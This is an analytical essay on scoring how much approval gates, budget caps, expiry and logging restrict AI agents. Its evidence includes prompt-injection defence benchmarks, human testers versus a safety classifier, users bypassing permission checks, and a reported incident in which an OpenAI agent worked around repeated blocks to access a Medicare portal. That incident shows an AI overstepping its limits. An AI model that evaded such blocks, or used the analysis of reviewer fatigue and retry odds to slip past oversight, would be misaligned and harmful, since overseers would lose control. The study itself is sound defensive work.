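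The measured effect of removing a constraint depends on what then happens to the actions it used to decide. Suppose a family removes the approval button from its shopping app. If the app treats a missing answer as a yes, every order goes through, and researchers will count all the orders the parents used to refuse as the button's effect. If it treats a missing answer as a no, every order fails, and the button appears to have increased the agent's freedom.

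Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, found a gap of this kind in a gateway they had built to screen agents' tool calls for planted instructions. Switching off the stage that judges borderline inputs changed between 12 and 674 of 25,000 decisions, depending on how they defined "off". When they instead left the stage running and replaced its verdicts with a constant, they found that the verdicts could change at most 152 decisions, because the gateway blocked most borderline inputs regardless of the verdict. Replacing the stage with a much stronger classifier made almost no difference.

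Few researchers guard against this. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 layered defences. Researchers had measured each part's contribution in 16 of them by removing or isolating parts, but had fully explained what happened to a removed part's inputs in only one.

The constant-verdict test would suit an approval gate well. The family could run the agent once with a reviewer who approves everything and once with one who refuses everything. The difference between the two runs is the most that any reviewer could change, and a third run with a real parent would show how much she actually changes.

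### Sharing credit between constraints

A constraint's measured effect also depends on which other constraints are present. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can run useful experiments, three prompts produced very different results when the model could spend freely on each call for data, but indistinguishable results when spending per call was tightly capped. A prompt's apparently large effect may therefore disappear when a cap is added.

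In the gate and cap example from the comparison of formulas, the gate alone stops 60 of 100 actions and the cap alone stops 30. Suppose an experiment finds that together they stop 72. The cap then contributes 30 if it is added first, but only 12 if it is added after the gate.

| Order | Gate adds | Cap adds |
|---|---|---|
| Gate first | 60 | 12 |
| Cap first | 42 | 30 |
| Average | 51 | 21 |

The average in the last row is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed as a fair way to divide what a group achieves together. If v(S) is the number of actions that a set of constraints S stops, and n is the number of constraints, the Shapley value of constraint j is

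φⱼ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S and j) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders of adding the constraints and S is the set that comes before j in each order. The values always add up to the total, here 51 + 21 = 72.

The simpler method, removing one constraint at a time from the full set, credits the gate with 42 stopped actions and the cap with 12, leaving 18 credited to neither. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has an extreme case in which three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one agent doesn't change the score, so this method gives each agent zero, while the Shapley value gives each a third of the points.

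Measuring Shapley values takes many experiments. Four constraints can be added in 24 orders, and averaging over those orders requires results for all 16 combinations. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five parts of an agent, such as tools, memory and planning, in more than 32,000 evaluations across several models and two benchmarks. On one benchmark, planning had a negative Shapley value, meaning that adding it lowered the agent's performance on average. An approval gate could also have a negative value if it tired the parent who reads the log.

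Liu also found that a plain sum of separate effects predicted the results better than a model that added a term for every pair, which gives some support to additive scores. But tools accounted for 70% of the total value, so the good fit may be weak evidence of how the other four parts combine, and none of the five was a constraint.

Shapley values are also awkward to use as weights. The gate's value of 51 is an average over agents with and without the cap. In the experiment, an agent with only the gate lost 60 actions, so a score based on 51 would overstate its freedom. A researcher who has tested all 16 combinations can look up the result for the agent's own combination and doesn't need weights. If there is only enough money to test each constraint separately, the multiplicative formula is probably the better way to combine the results.

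### Less harm, same freedom

A constraint can prevent most of the harm an agent would do while barely limiting its freedom. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier (a second AI model) reviews risky actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. It missed 17% of a separate set of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 10% to 30%.

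If, for illustration, one action in a thousand is dangerous, this classifier has an effect of 0.83 on dangerous actions and about 0.005 on actions overall. Used alone, the classifier's fast first stage missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, about twenty times as many as the full version.

Strictly, a net discretion score should use a constraint's effect on all actions, but a gate that blocks only harmful actions would then barely change the score. A family would want the score to distinguish an agent that can delete the family's photographs from one that can't. Counting only harmful actions shows this difference but ignores how much a constraint hinders useful work. Researchers have measured effects on harm more often, so the weights in this section estimate the share of harmful actions that a constraint stops.

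### Human and automated review in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review an agent's actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it had no consequences.

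The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The decline supports the idea that a gate gets weaker as it sends more requests. It also means one gate can affect two agents quite differently. If one agent asks five times a day and the other asks sixty times, the same parent will probably stop a larger share of the first agent's bad orders. Anthropic doesn't report whether the position of each dangerous command in the session was randomized, so part of the decline could reflect differences between testers with short and long sessions.

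The two reviewers, the classifier and the testers, are a real example of two overlapping constraints. Both blocked 137 commands, the classifier blocked another 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed, for a total of 943. The table compares this total with the number each formula predicts from the reviewers' separate results.

| Method | Commands blocked by testers, classifier or both |
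|---|---|
| Additive formula | 1,080, more than the study contained |
| Multiplicative formula | 953 |
| Actual overlap | 943 |
| Weakest-link formula | 937 |

The actual figure falls between the multiplicative and weakest-link predictions, so the testers and the classifier tended to catch the same commands. The Shapley values are 868.5 commands for the classifier and 74.5 for the testers, the latter about half of what the testers blocked alone. These values assume that people would review just as carefully with the classifier running, but Anthropic didn't test the two together, and people who know software is also checking may well pay less attention.

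Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in an announcement that made that product the default, so it had an interest in finding a large gap between the classifier and the testers. Modest flaws in the study probably couldn't reverse a gap this large, but the exact figure of 13.6% is less certain. With 1,053 testers, chance would move it by only about two points either way. The bigger uncertainty is whether people reviewing their own work would behave like the testers.

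### A simulated purchasing department

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) compares five ways of controlling a simulated purchasing agent that tries to spend as much as possible. In each episode, the agent places 1,000 orders under three rules: orders above 50,000 euros need approval, new suppliers need a review, and the agent should slow down once it has spent 475,000 euros within 24 hours. The table gives the average number of violations per episode over 50 random runs.

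| Control | Large orders without approval | Spending over the limit | New suppliers without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit after the fact | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 |
| Filter on the agent's text output | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 |
| Fixed workflow rules | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 |
| Policy engine that checks each order | 0 | 937.1 | 0 |
| SARC, with checks before, during and after each order | 0 | 98.8 | 0 |

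The way Besanson built the simulation explains why these results, read as weights, would give an approval gate an effect of 1 on large orders and logging an effect of 0. The gate works perfectly in the main runs, and nobody uses the audit to stop or change the agent. The figure of 26.8 large orders is also close to the 26.6 implied by the assumed spread of order sizes. The 89.5% drop in spending violations between the last two rows comes from the rule that slows the agent down, and Besanson notes that a policy engine with the same rule should do about as well.

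A simulation is more informative about how results change with the assumptions. With a check that misses 10% of violations and fails to run 5% of the time, 3.66 large orders per episode get through instead of none. Multiplying the two success rates (0.9 × 0.95) predicts about 3.9, so the errors combine roughly as if they were independent. Gates also create work for people. In the simulation, SARC sends about 160 cases per episode to human reviewers, which is 16 hours of work at six minutes each. The simulation leaves out reviewer fatigue, which the Claude Code testers suggest would occur.

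### Adding limits one at a time

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a security system with limits that resemble budget caps. Before an agent starts, the system turns the user's request into rules, such as "at most three emails" or "at most $200 per transfer". It also learns from earlier runs of similar tasks which tools an agent normally needs and how many calls and tokens it uses. Software then checks every action against these rules. Most of the researchers work at Perplexity, an AI search company, and they too were testing their own system.

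They attacked agents with instructions planted in web pages, files and other outside content. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when not under attack.

| Benchmark | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, RATION | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
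| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

A simpler defence, which restricts the agent to a few tools chosen in advance, cut successful attacks on DTap to 11.2%, a lower rate than under RATION. But agents under it completed only 29% of ordinary tasks. A score based on harm would rate the two defences as similar constraints because it leaves out task completion.

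Du and colleagues also switched on RATION's controls one after another, which gives a rough idea of what a budget cap adds.

| Controls in force | Attacks on AgentDyn | Attacks on DTap's telecom tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| User's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| User's limits on totals added | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| List of permitted tools added | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Thresholds on calls and tokens added | 1.4% | 6.4% |

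Limits on totals stopped 59% of the attacks that still succeeded on AgentDyn, but only 15% on the telecom tasks. The thresholds on calls and tokens, which also work somewhat like caps, stopped 76% of the remaining attacks on AgentDyn and none on the telecom tasks. Because the researchers added the controls in only one order, their results don't give Shapley values. Limits on totals might have appeared much more effective if they had been added first.

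The effects also shrink when attackers adapt. On the telecom tasks, RATION stopped 85% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Against attacks that used repeated trials to find a way past RATION, the figure fell to 63%. Most of those that succeeded exploited the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION was designed to treat as trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run cut the success rate of these attacks from 15.7% to 1.2%.

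### Expiry and logging

No published experiment seems to have measured how much harm an agent does with and without an expiry. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which agents' sessions ended on time in all five trials of each condition. This shows the expiry worked, but not what the agents would have done with more time.

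A better experiment could build on *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which measures how much authority an agent still holds but no longer needs at each step. If a shopping agent finishes its work in one hour but its credentials last for 24, it has 23 hours of authority that nobody meant it to use. A two-hour expiry would reduce that to one hour. Yu and colleagues don't claim that their results carry over to other tasks or models.

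Expiry would also need testing together with approval gates. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that making people renew an agent's authority too often causes fatigue and leads them to grant broad, lasting approvals. A very short expiry could therefore leave an agent with more freedom than a moderate expiry would.

The closest test of logging is Besanson's audit, which assumes that the log changes nothing. A real test would give logs to two groups of people and have only one group read them and act on what they find. Otherwise the experiment would measure only whether the agent behaves differently when software is recording it.

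### The effect weights

These are the effects for the scoring examples. Only the first comes from a measurement, and all four are illustrative.

| Constraint | Effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | 0.14 | Testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| Budget cap | 0.5 | Assumed; measured effects of similar limits range from 0 to 0.94 |
| Expiry | 0.3 | Assumed |
| Logging | 0.1 | Assumed |

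The approval gate was the strongest constraint in the earlier illustrations and is now nearly the weakest. That ranking depends heavily on who reviews the requests. The gate's effect would be about 0.05 with a tired person and 0.89 with Anthropic's classifier, so a scorer should probably list human and automated gates separately.

The figure of 0.14 also counts only refusals, so it leaves out losses from delay. A shopping agent that finds shoes on sale at noon may lose the offer if the parent doesn't approve the purchase until evening. In the Claude Code study, every dangerous command reached a tester. If an agent could avoid the gate half the time, the effect would fall to 0.07.

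### Rare harms, long use and real stakes

Experiments are poor at measuring rare harms. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 tasks, researchers would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, and many more to measure how much a constraint reduces it. Researchers can provoke harm with attacks instead, but then the result depends on how vulnerable the agent already was.

In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, automated review reduced the success rate of planted instructions against a GPT-5.6 Sol agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, from 19% to 5.8%, an effect of about 0.7. Anthropic's latest models in auto mode resisted every attack, but only 0.09% of attacks succeeded even without permission checks. That left too few attacks for the test to show how much auto mode's classifier contributes.

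Experiments are also short. The repair agents had at most ten turns, and the testers' attention dropped within a single session. Over several months, people might become even less careful, or learn which requests deserve a closer look. They may also change the agent's rules, for example by allowing a whole class of actions to stop the requests.

The testers also had little at stake, because the code wasn't theirs and approving a bad command had no consequences for them. A programmer whose own database is at risk might read each request more carefully. But a programmer with a deadline has a reason to approve requests quickly, which the testers may not have had. The effect of a gate in real use could therefore be higher or lower than 0.14.

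## Deployed agents: usage records and incident reports

People who use Claude Code on their own projects have more to lose than Anthropic's testers had, but they too approve almost all of its permission prompts. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% earlier in 2026 and 97% in August. But in August it also reported that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

Usage records cover real work with real consequences, but nobody ran the same sessions without the constraint, so the records don't show directly what it changed.

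### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. That may well be right, but the approval rate alone can't show it. Let b be the share of requests that are dangerous, m the share of dangerous requests that the user refuses, and g the share of harmless requests that the user refuses. Then

refusal rate = b × m + (1 − b) × g

Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a thousand is dangerous. Claude Code's users approve a smaller share of requests than either a perfect reviewer, who would refuse only the dangerous ones and approve 99.9%, or someone who never reads the requests and approves 100%.

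Most of the users' refusals probably have little to do with danger. If users refused only dangerous commands, and caught them as rarely as the testers did (13.6%), then 22% of all requests would have to be dangerous to produce a refusal rate of 3%, which is hard to believe of a coding tool. A programmer may refuse a harmless command because she wants to fix the problem another way. This still limits the agent's freedom, so a score that counts all actions should include it. On that basis, the gate has an effect of about 0.03 on the actions the agent asks to take. The 0.14 in the effect weights applies only to dangerous actions.

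The true effect could be larger, because an agent might avoid proposing actions that the user would refuse. Suppose an agent would carry out 100 actions without a gate. With the gate, it never proposes 20 of them, and the user refuses 3% of the other 80. The gate has stopped 22.4 actions on average, but the record contains only 2.4 refusals. The agent may hold back without fearing refusal, for example because its instructions list what needs permission or because the text it is working from includes an earlier refusal.

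A refusal at the gate can also have less effect than it appears to. When the auto mode classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. If a parent refuses a pair of red shoes and the shopping agent then orders the same shoes in blue, the gate has changed only the colour.

The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is similarly ambiguous. The refusal rate fell by more than half, perhaps because users became less careful or because the agent made fewer bad requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. Among the company's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The two approval rates may also not be fully comparable, because Anthropic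 doesn't explain how it calculated them.

Users reject plans at thirteen times the rate of single commands, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans, but this doesn't make a plan gate thirteen times as strong. A session with one plan and fifty permission prompts would have an average of 0.39 rejected plans and 1.5 rejected commands. If rejections were independent, 78% of such sessions would contain at least one rejected command. But rejecting a plan can change all fifty actions, while rejecting a command may change only one. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for a better one, and Anthropic doesn't report what the agents did next.

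### Gates that users remove

An approval rate includes only the prompts that users still see. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. It reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad in practice. If both figures are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule let most shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

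A scorer who read only the product's documentation would record an approval gate for all these users. If the gate has an effect of 0.14 where it operates, and a quarter of sessions start without it, its average effect across sessions is at most about 0.11. The broad rules would lower the average further, but Anthropic counts rules by user and bypasses by session, so a scorer can't simply combine the two figures.

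From 14 August, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so the classifier checks commands that were no longer being sent to a person. The June figures predate this change to the default gate, so any weight based on them needs a date.

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. In Anthropic's autonomy study, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Over roughly the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by intervening when something needs correcting instead of approving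 each step.

The figures fit that explanation, but people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning. People also often interrupt for reasons unrelated to control. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

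Interrupting also works only if someone is watching. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. A family that replaces its approval button with a stop button will therefore have the least control over the longest jobs.

The study also examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from businesses and developers who build on Anthropic's models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Of all calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. These figures don't separate gates from caps, expiries or logs. Claude classified the calls, and in checks it sometimes identified a human who wasn't there, so the human-involvement figures are upper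 bounds.

Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. That seems to favour logs over gates, since someone who reads a log in time can undo most reversible actions. But 0.8% of this sample is about 8,000 calls, and a gate on those alone would interrupt people much less than a gate on everything. Reading a private file is also hard to classify, because it changes nothing that would need to be restored but can't be undone.

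Anthropic argues from this study that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has a commercial reason to oppose the requirement. Its records clearly show the friction, but they are much less clear about safety because they don't show what would have happened if the same users had kept requiring approval.

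### Designed and actual discretion

Political scientists have the same problem with written rules. Gastinger and Heldt distinguish the *designed* discretion that a law gives the European Commission from the *actual* discretion the Commission has in practice. They argue that software can now estimate designed discretion accurately enough across all EU secondary legislation, so researchers should turn to actual discretion. They propose using the index to guide an investigation of the facts, and illustrate this with the EU's development cooperation instrument.

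The same approach would suit agents. A scorer could start from the written constraints and check each against the record. The shopping agent with two of the four constraints, a gate and a log, has a designed discretion of 0.4. Suppose the records show that a parent has told the app to stop asking about five of its eight kinds of decision, and that nobody has ever opened the log. The gate now covers three kinds out of eight. If the unread log counts as absent, f is 0.375/4, or about 0.09, and actual discretion is about 0.73. (These numbers are illustrative.)

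The designed score, which is based on the agent's written rules, can also overstate its freedom, for example when the agent asks about every purchase although its rules require this only above 100 euros. Reporting the designed and actual scores side by side would be more useful than replacing one with the other, because the operator can use the gap to see which rule has stopped working.

A procedure can also constrain an agency without giving its principal more control. The "deck-stacking" theory of US administrative law holds that legislators choose procedures that bias an agency towards the groups they favour. Balla tested the theory in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (2014, first printed in 1998), using a reform of how US Medicare pays doctors. The agency had to publish its proposals and accept public comments. It responded more to doctors who expected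 their fees to fall than to the doctors the reform was meant to help.

The result suggests only that some procedures don't work as instruments of political control, and Balla doesn't conclude that Congress had little influence. A coder would still reasonably mark the comment process as a constraint, since it exposed the agency to pressure, even though that pressure didn't favour the people Congress intended.

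Something similar could happen with a family's shopping agent that has to consult customer reviews before it buys. The rule narrows the agent's choices, but it also gives influence to sellers who can plant favourable reviews. The agent's net discretion score would fall even though the family had gained no control. The family would have to look at the agent's purchases to find out whose wishes it follows.

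### What developers disclose

Coding the constraints on a large number of agents requires public documents about those agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most systematic collection, covering 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers filled in 45 fields per agent from public information and correspondence with developers, without testing the products. The table shows how far the fields match the four constraints.

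| Constraint | Field in the index | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Which actions need the user's approval | Three command-line agents ask before sensitive operations such as editing files; four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as payments |
| Budget cap | None; the nearest is usage monitoring | Twelve agents offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit |
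| Expiry | None | None |
| Logging | How users can see what the agent does | Ten agents show detailed traces of their actions; six show only summarized reasoning |

Twenty agents also have a documented way to pause or stop them, and four run autonomously without one. A list of constraints for agents should arguably include a stop control, since Claude Code's users do use theirs.

The index shows that people can code agents' documents consistently. Seven of the researchers filled in the fields, at least one other checked each entry, and they had to settle discrepancies in only 37 of the 1,350 fields. Missing information is a bigger problem. The AI Agent Index website reports that the researchers found nothing public for 227 fields. They use "None found" for no public information and "None" for confirmed absence. A scorer who counted both as 0 would make an agent look freer just because its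 developer publishes little.

The 30 agents are too few to repeat the factor analysis that supports equal weights for statutes. The standard error of a correlation is about 0.18, three times as large as for the statutes and larger than the statutes' average correlation of 0.15. The index also has direct fields for only two of the four constraints. These fields give a single correlation, which is not enough to estimate two separate loadings.

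Adding the 67 agents from the previous edition would help less than it seems, because only nine fields are unchanged between the editions and some products may appear in both. The agents are also not independent cases. Of the 30 in the current edition, five come from OpenAI and three from Google, and nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

A larger sample could still produce the wrong factor, because developers differ widely in how much they document. Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight safety fields for Claude Code, but on only one each for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus. If a coder recorded undocumented constraints as absent, the columns would correlate because of these differences in documentation. The factor would then reflect developers' openness, and its loadings would show which constraints open companies tend to document.

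It may also be better to sample customers' configurations than products. HubSpot, a business software company, lets customers build agents whose actions need approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. Two customers can therefore have very different constraints on the same product. A platform could contribute thousands of configurations, with actual settings for caps and expiries, which would be a much better basis for a factor analysis than thirty product descriptions.

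### A record that nobody read in time

Incident reports cover the rare cases in which a constraint failed badly, which usage statistics tend to miss. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, describe how an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI was running the agent in an internal evaluation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, but the portal was real. The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it accessed patient records.

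The dates in the table come from Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's account and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing past training and evaluation runs | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, a government agency | 84 |
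| 11 September | The agency reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

For about 70% of the 84 days before the email, no one at OpenAI noticed what the agent had done. The other 26 days or so came after the discovery. OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Australian government systems also failed to detect the access, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

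OpenAI evidently had enough of a record to identify the June access in August. Nobody looked at the record before then, so it did not limit the agent at the time. The agent would still get full credit for logging if it were scored with a checklist.

How much a log protects depends on how quickly the harm builds up. Suppose a shopping agent would overspend by 10 euros a day for 90 days, or 900 euros in all, if nobody stopped it. A family that reads the log every evening can stop it after losing 10 euros. If the company behind the app finds the problem on day 58 and stops the agent, the loss is 580 euros. If the company only tells the family, and does so on day 84, the loss is 840 euros. If all the harm happens on the first day, as when an agent copies private files, even a family that reads the log every evening can only stop the agent from doing it again.

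The Medicare access seems to have caused no visible damage, so nothing prompted a complaint. A different incident led to its discovery. In July, OpenAI's systems were involved in unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI began its wider review partly because of that. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, a fire alarm about one incident set off a wider police patrol. Without the July incident, the June record might have stayed unread for much longer.

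The review shows that a record let OpenAI connect a particular access to its own agent, describe what the agent had reached and notify the organisations concerned. Such evidence matters for liability. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones for AI. In this case, though, the evidence belonged to the company that might be liable, and the government learned of it only when the company chose to write.

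### Why incidents give no success rate

A constraint's success rate is the fraction of attempted harmful actions that it stops. Incident reports record only failures, and not all of them. A constraint that has failed once could have a success rate of 0% if that was its only test, or 99.99% if it had also stopped 9,999 harmful actions that nobody reported.

Many failures also go unreported. Suppose two companies each have ten serious failures a year. One keeps good logs and reads them, so it finds and discloses eight, while the other finds and discloses only one. Counting reported incidents would make the first company's constraints look eight times worse. Public attention also distorts the count. Staufer and colleagues list known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of their 30 agents, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, which a great many people use and examine.

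Anthropic tried to approximate the rate of harmful actions by having a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic counts this as evidence that auto mode is safer than manual approval.

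This comparison is weak evidence because the percentages leave out how often sessions get flagged. If the systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, the flagged manual sessions would include about 6 harmful ones and the flagged auto mode sessions about 7, so auto mode would be slightly worse despite its lower percentage. These counts are invented, and the real ones could just as easily strengthen Anthropic's case. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The tester experiment avoids this problem because it gave the classifier and the people the same commands.

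Even with a complete record, an analyst would have to decide whether one test is a single attempt or a whole episode. Albanese said that the Medicare portal had returned blocks telling the agent "no" before the agent found a way around them. The portal's controls succeeded several times and then failed if each attempt is a test, but they only failed if the whole episode is one test. If a control stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

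Limiting the number of attempts can therefore help more than improving the control. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. An agent that can make only three attempts gets past the same 99% control 3% of the time, and one that can make twenty gets past it 18% of the time. The limit makes the control more effective without changing what it allows.

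Incidents are more useful for correcting enforcement strength. One confirmed failure rules out a strength of 1 for that constraint in that system, even if the design documents suggested that the constraint could not be bypassed. The incident can also show which constraints failed together and how long the failure went unnoticed. To estimate a failure rate, an operator also needs to count refusals, near misses and uneventful sessions, starting before anything goes wrong.

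## Expert judgment: weights from surveys and panels

No published experiment shows how much an expiry restricts an agent, and incident reports can't show how often a log prevents harm. A scorer who needs weights for all four constraints can still ask people who know agents well. The answers will depend heavily on how the scorer words the question.

### Dividing points and comparing pairs

The simplest method is to give each expert 100 points to divide among the constraints. It takes a minute, and the weights add up to 1 automatically. But splitting one constraint into two can inflate its weight here too. An expert with no strong opinion might give 25 points to each of four constraints, one of which is logging. If the list instead has two kinds of log, the same expert might give 20 points to each of the five items, which raises the total for logging from 25 to 40.

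In the *analytic hierarchy process*, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, experts judge which of two constraints is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). They repeat this for every pair. Four constraints require six comparisons, and the fourteen categories of the statutory index would require 91.

Suppose an expert says that an approval gate is three times as important as a budget cap, that a cap is three times as important as an expiry, and that a gate is three times as important as an expiry. These answers conflict, because the first two imply that the gate is nine times as important as the expiry. The process finds a compromise. With three constraints, each weight is proportional to the geometric mean of that constraint's comparisons, counting its comparison with itself as 1:

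| | Gate | Cap | Expiry | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.08 | 0.58 |
| Cap | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Expiry | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

A *consistency ratio* then compares the expert's contradictions with those in random answers. Here it is about 0.12, slightly above the conventional limit of 0.10, so the scorer would ask the expert to reconsider. This check isn't available when experts divide 100 points instead.

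### Importance and trade-offs

In both methods, experts usually judge how important each constraint is, but an additive score needs weights that reflect how much each constraint restricts the agent relative to the others. If the gate has a weight of 0.40 and the log 0.20, removing the gate frees the agent twice as much as removing the log. An auditor might call logging the most important constraint because nobody can investigate an incident without a record. That is a good reason to require logs, but it doesn't show how much a log restricts the agent.

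Like a checklist, an importance rating also doesn't reflect how strict a constraint is. An expert asked about "budget caps" will give the same answer whether the cap is tight or loose.

*Swing weighting* avoids both problems by having experts rate specific changes. The scorer describes an agent with none of the four constraints, then states exactly what each constraint would add: a parent approves every order, spending stops at 50 euros a week, the credentials lapse after a month, and a parent reads the log every evening. The expert picks the constraint that would remove the most freedom if added, rates that change 100, and rates the other three changes relative to it. Each weight is the constraint's rating divided by the total, here 250. The scoring examples use these as the expert weights, and all of the ratings are illustrative.

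| Constraint | Swing rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | 100 | 0.40 |
| Budget cap | 62.5 | 0.25 |
| Expiry | 37.5 | 0.15 |
| Logging | 50 | 0.20 |

The scorer can check the ratings by asking the expert about their implications. The ratings for the cap and the expiry add up to 100, the same as the gate's rating, which implies that an agent with only a gate is exactly as free as an agent with only a cap and an expiry. If the expert disagrees, either the ratings are wrong or the constraints' effects aren't additive. An expert who thinks that the cap and the expiry mostly prevent the same purchases would be right to disagree, and no set of additive weights could represent that opinion.

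Logging gets a higher rating than expiry here even though it blocks no actions. This is defensible only because the description includes a parent who reads the log every evening. Without that detail, each expert would have to guess whether anyone reads it, and the average rating would mix their guesses with their opinions about logs.

Swing ratings are relative, so a scorer who wants to multiply effects also needs to ask the panel how much of the agent's freedom the gate would remove on its own. If the panel says half, the other ratings imply effects of about 0.31 for the cap, 0.19 for the expiry and 0.25 for the log. An agent with all four constraints would keep about 21% of its delegated authority under the multiplicative formula, compared with none under the weighted additive one. Experts will probably find it harder to estimate the gate's effect than to make the comparisons.

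### A survey on presidential discretion

Kenneth Lowande and Charles Shipan measured how much freedom US presidents have to change policy without Congress by asking scholars to compare policy areas rather than rate them numerically. For *Where Is Presidential Power*, they invited 173 scholars who study presidents and the executive branch. In spring 2019, 128 completed the survey, most of them political scientists or legal scholars. Each saw 20 random pairs drawn from 54 policy areas, such as national parks and media regulation, and picked the area in which the president has more discretion.

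That makes 2,560 comparisons among 1,431 possible pairs, or fewer than two per pair. A statistical model can still place every area on one scale, because each area appears in about 95 comparisons. The probability that expert k picks area j over area i is

P = exp(qₖ(dⱼ − dᵢ)) / (1 + exp(qₖ(dⱼ − dᵢ)))

where dⱼ and dᵢ are the president's discretion in the two areas, and qₖ reflects how far the expert's choices agree with everyone else's. If qₖ is 1 and area j is one unit ahead, the expert picks j 73% of the time. If qₖ is 0, the expert might as well toss a coin.

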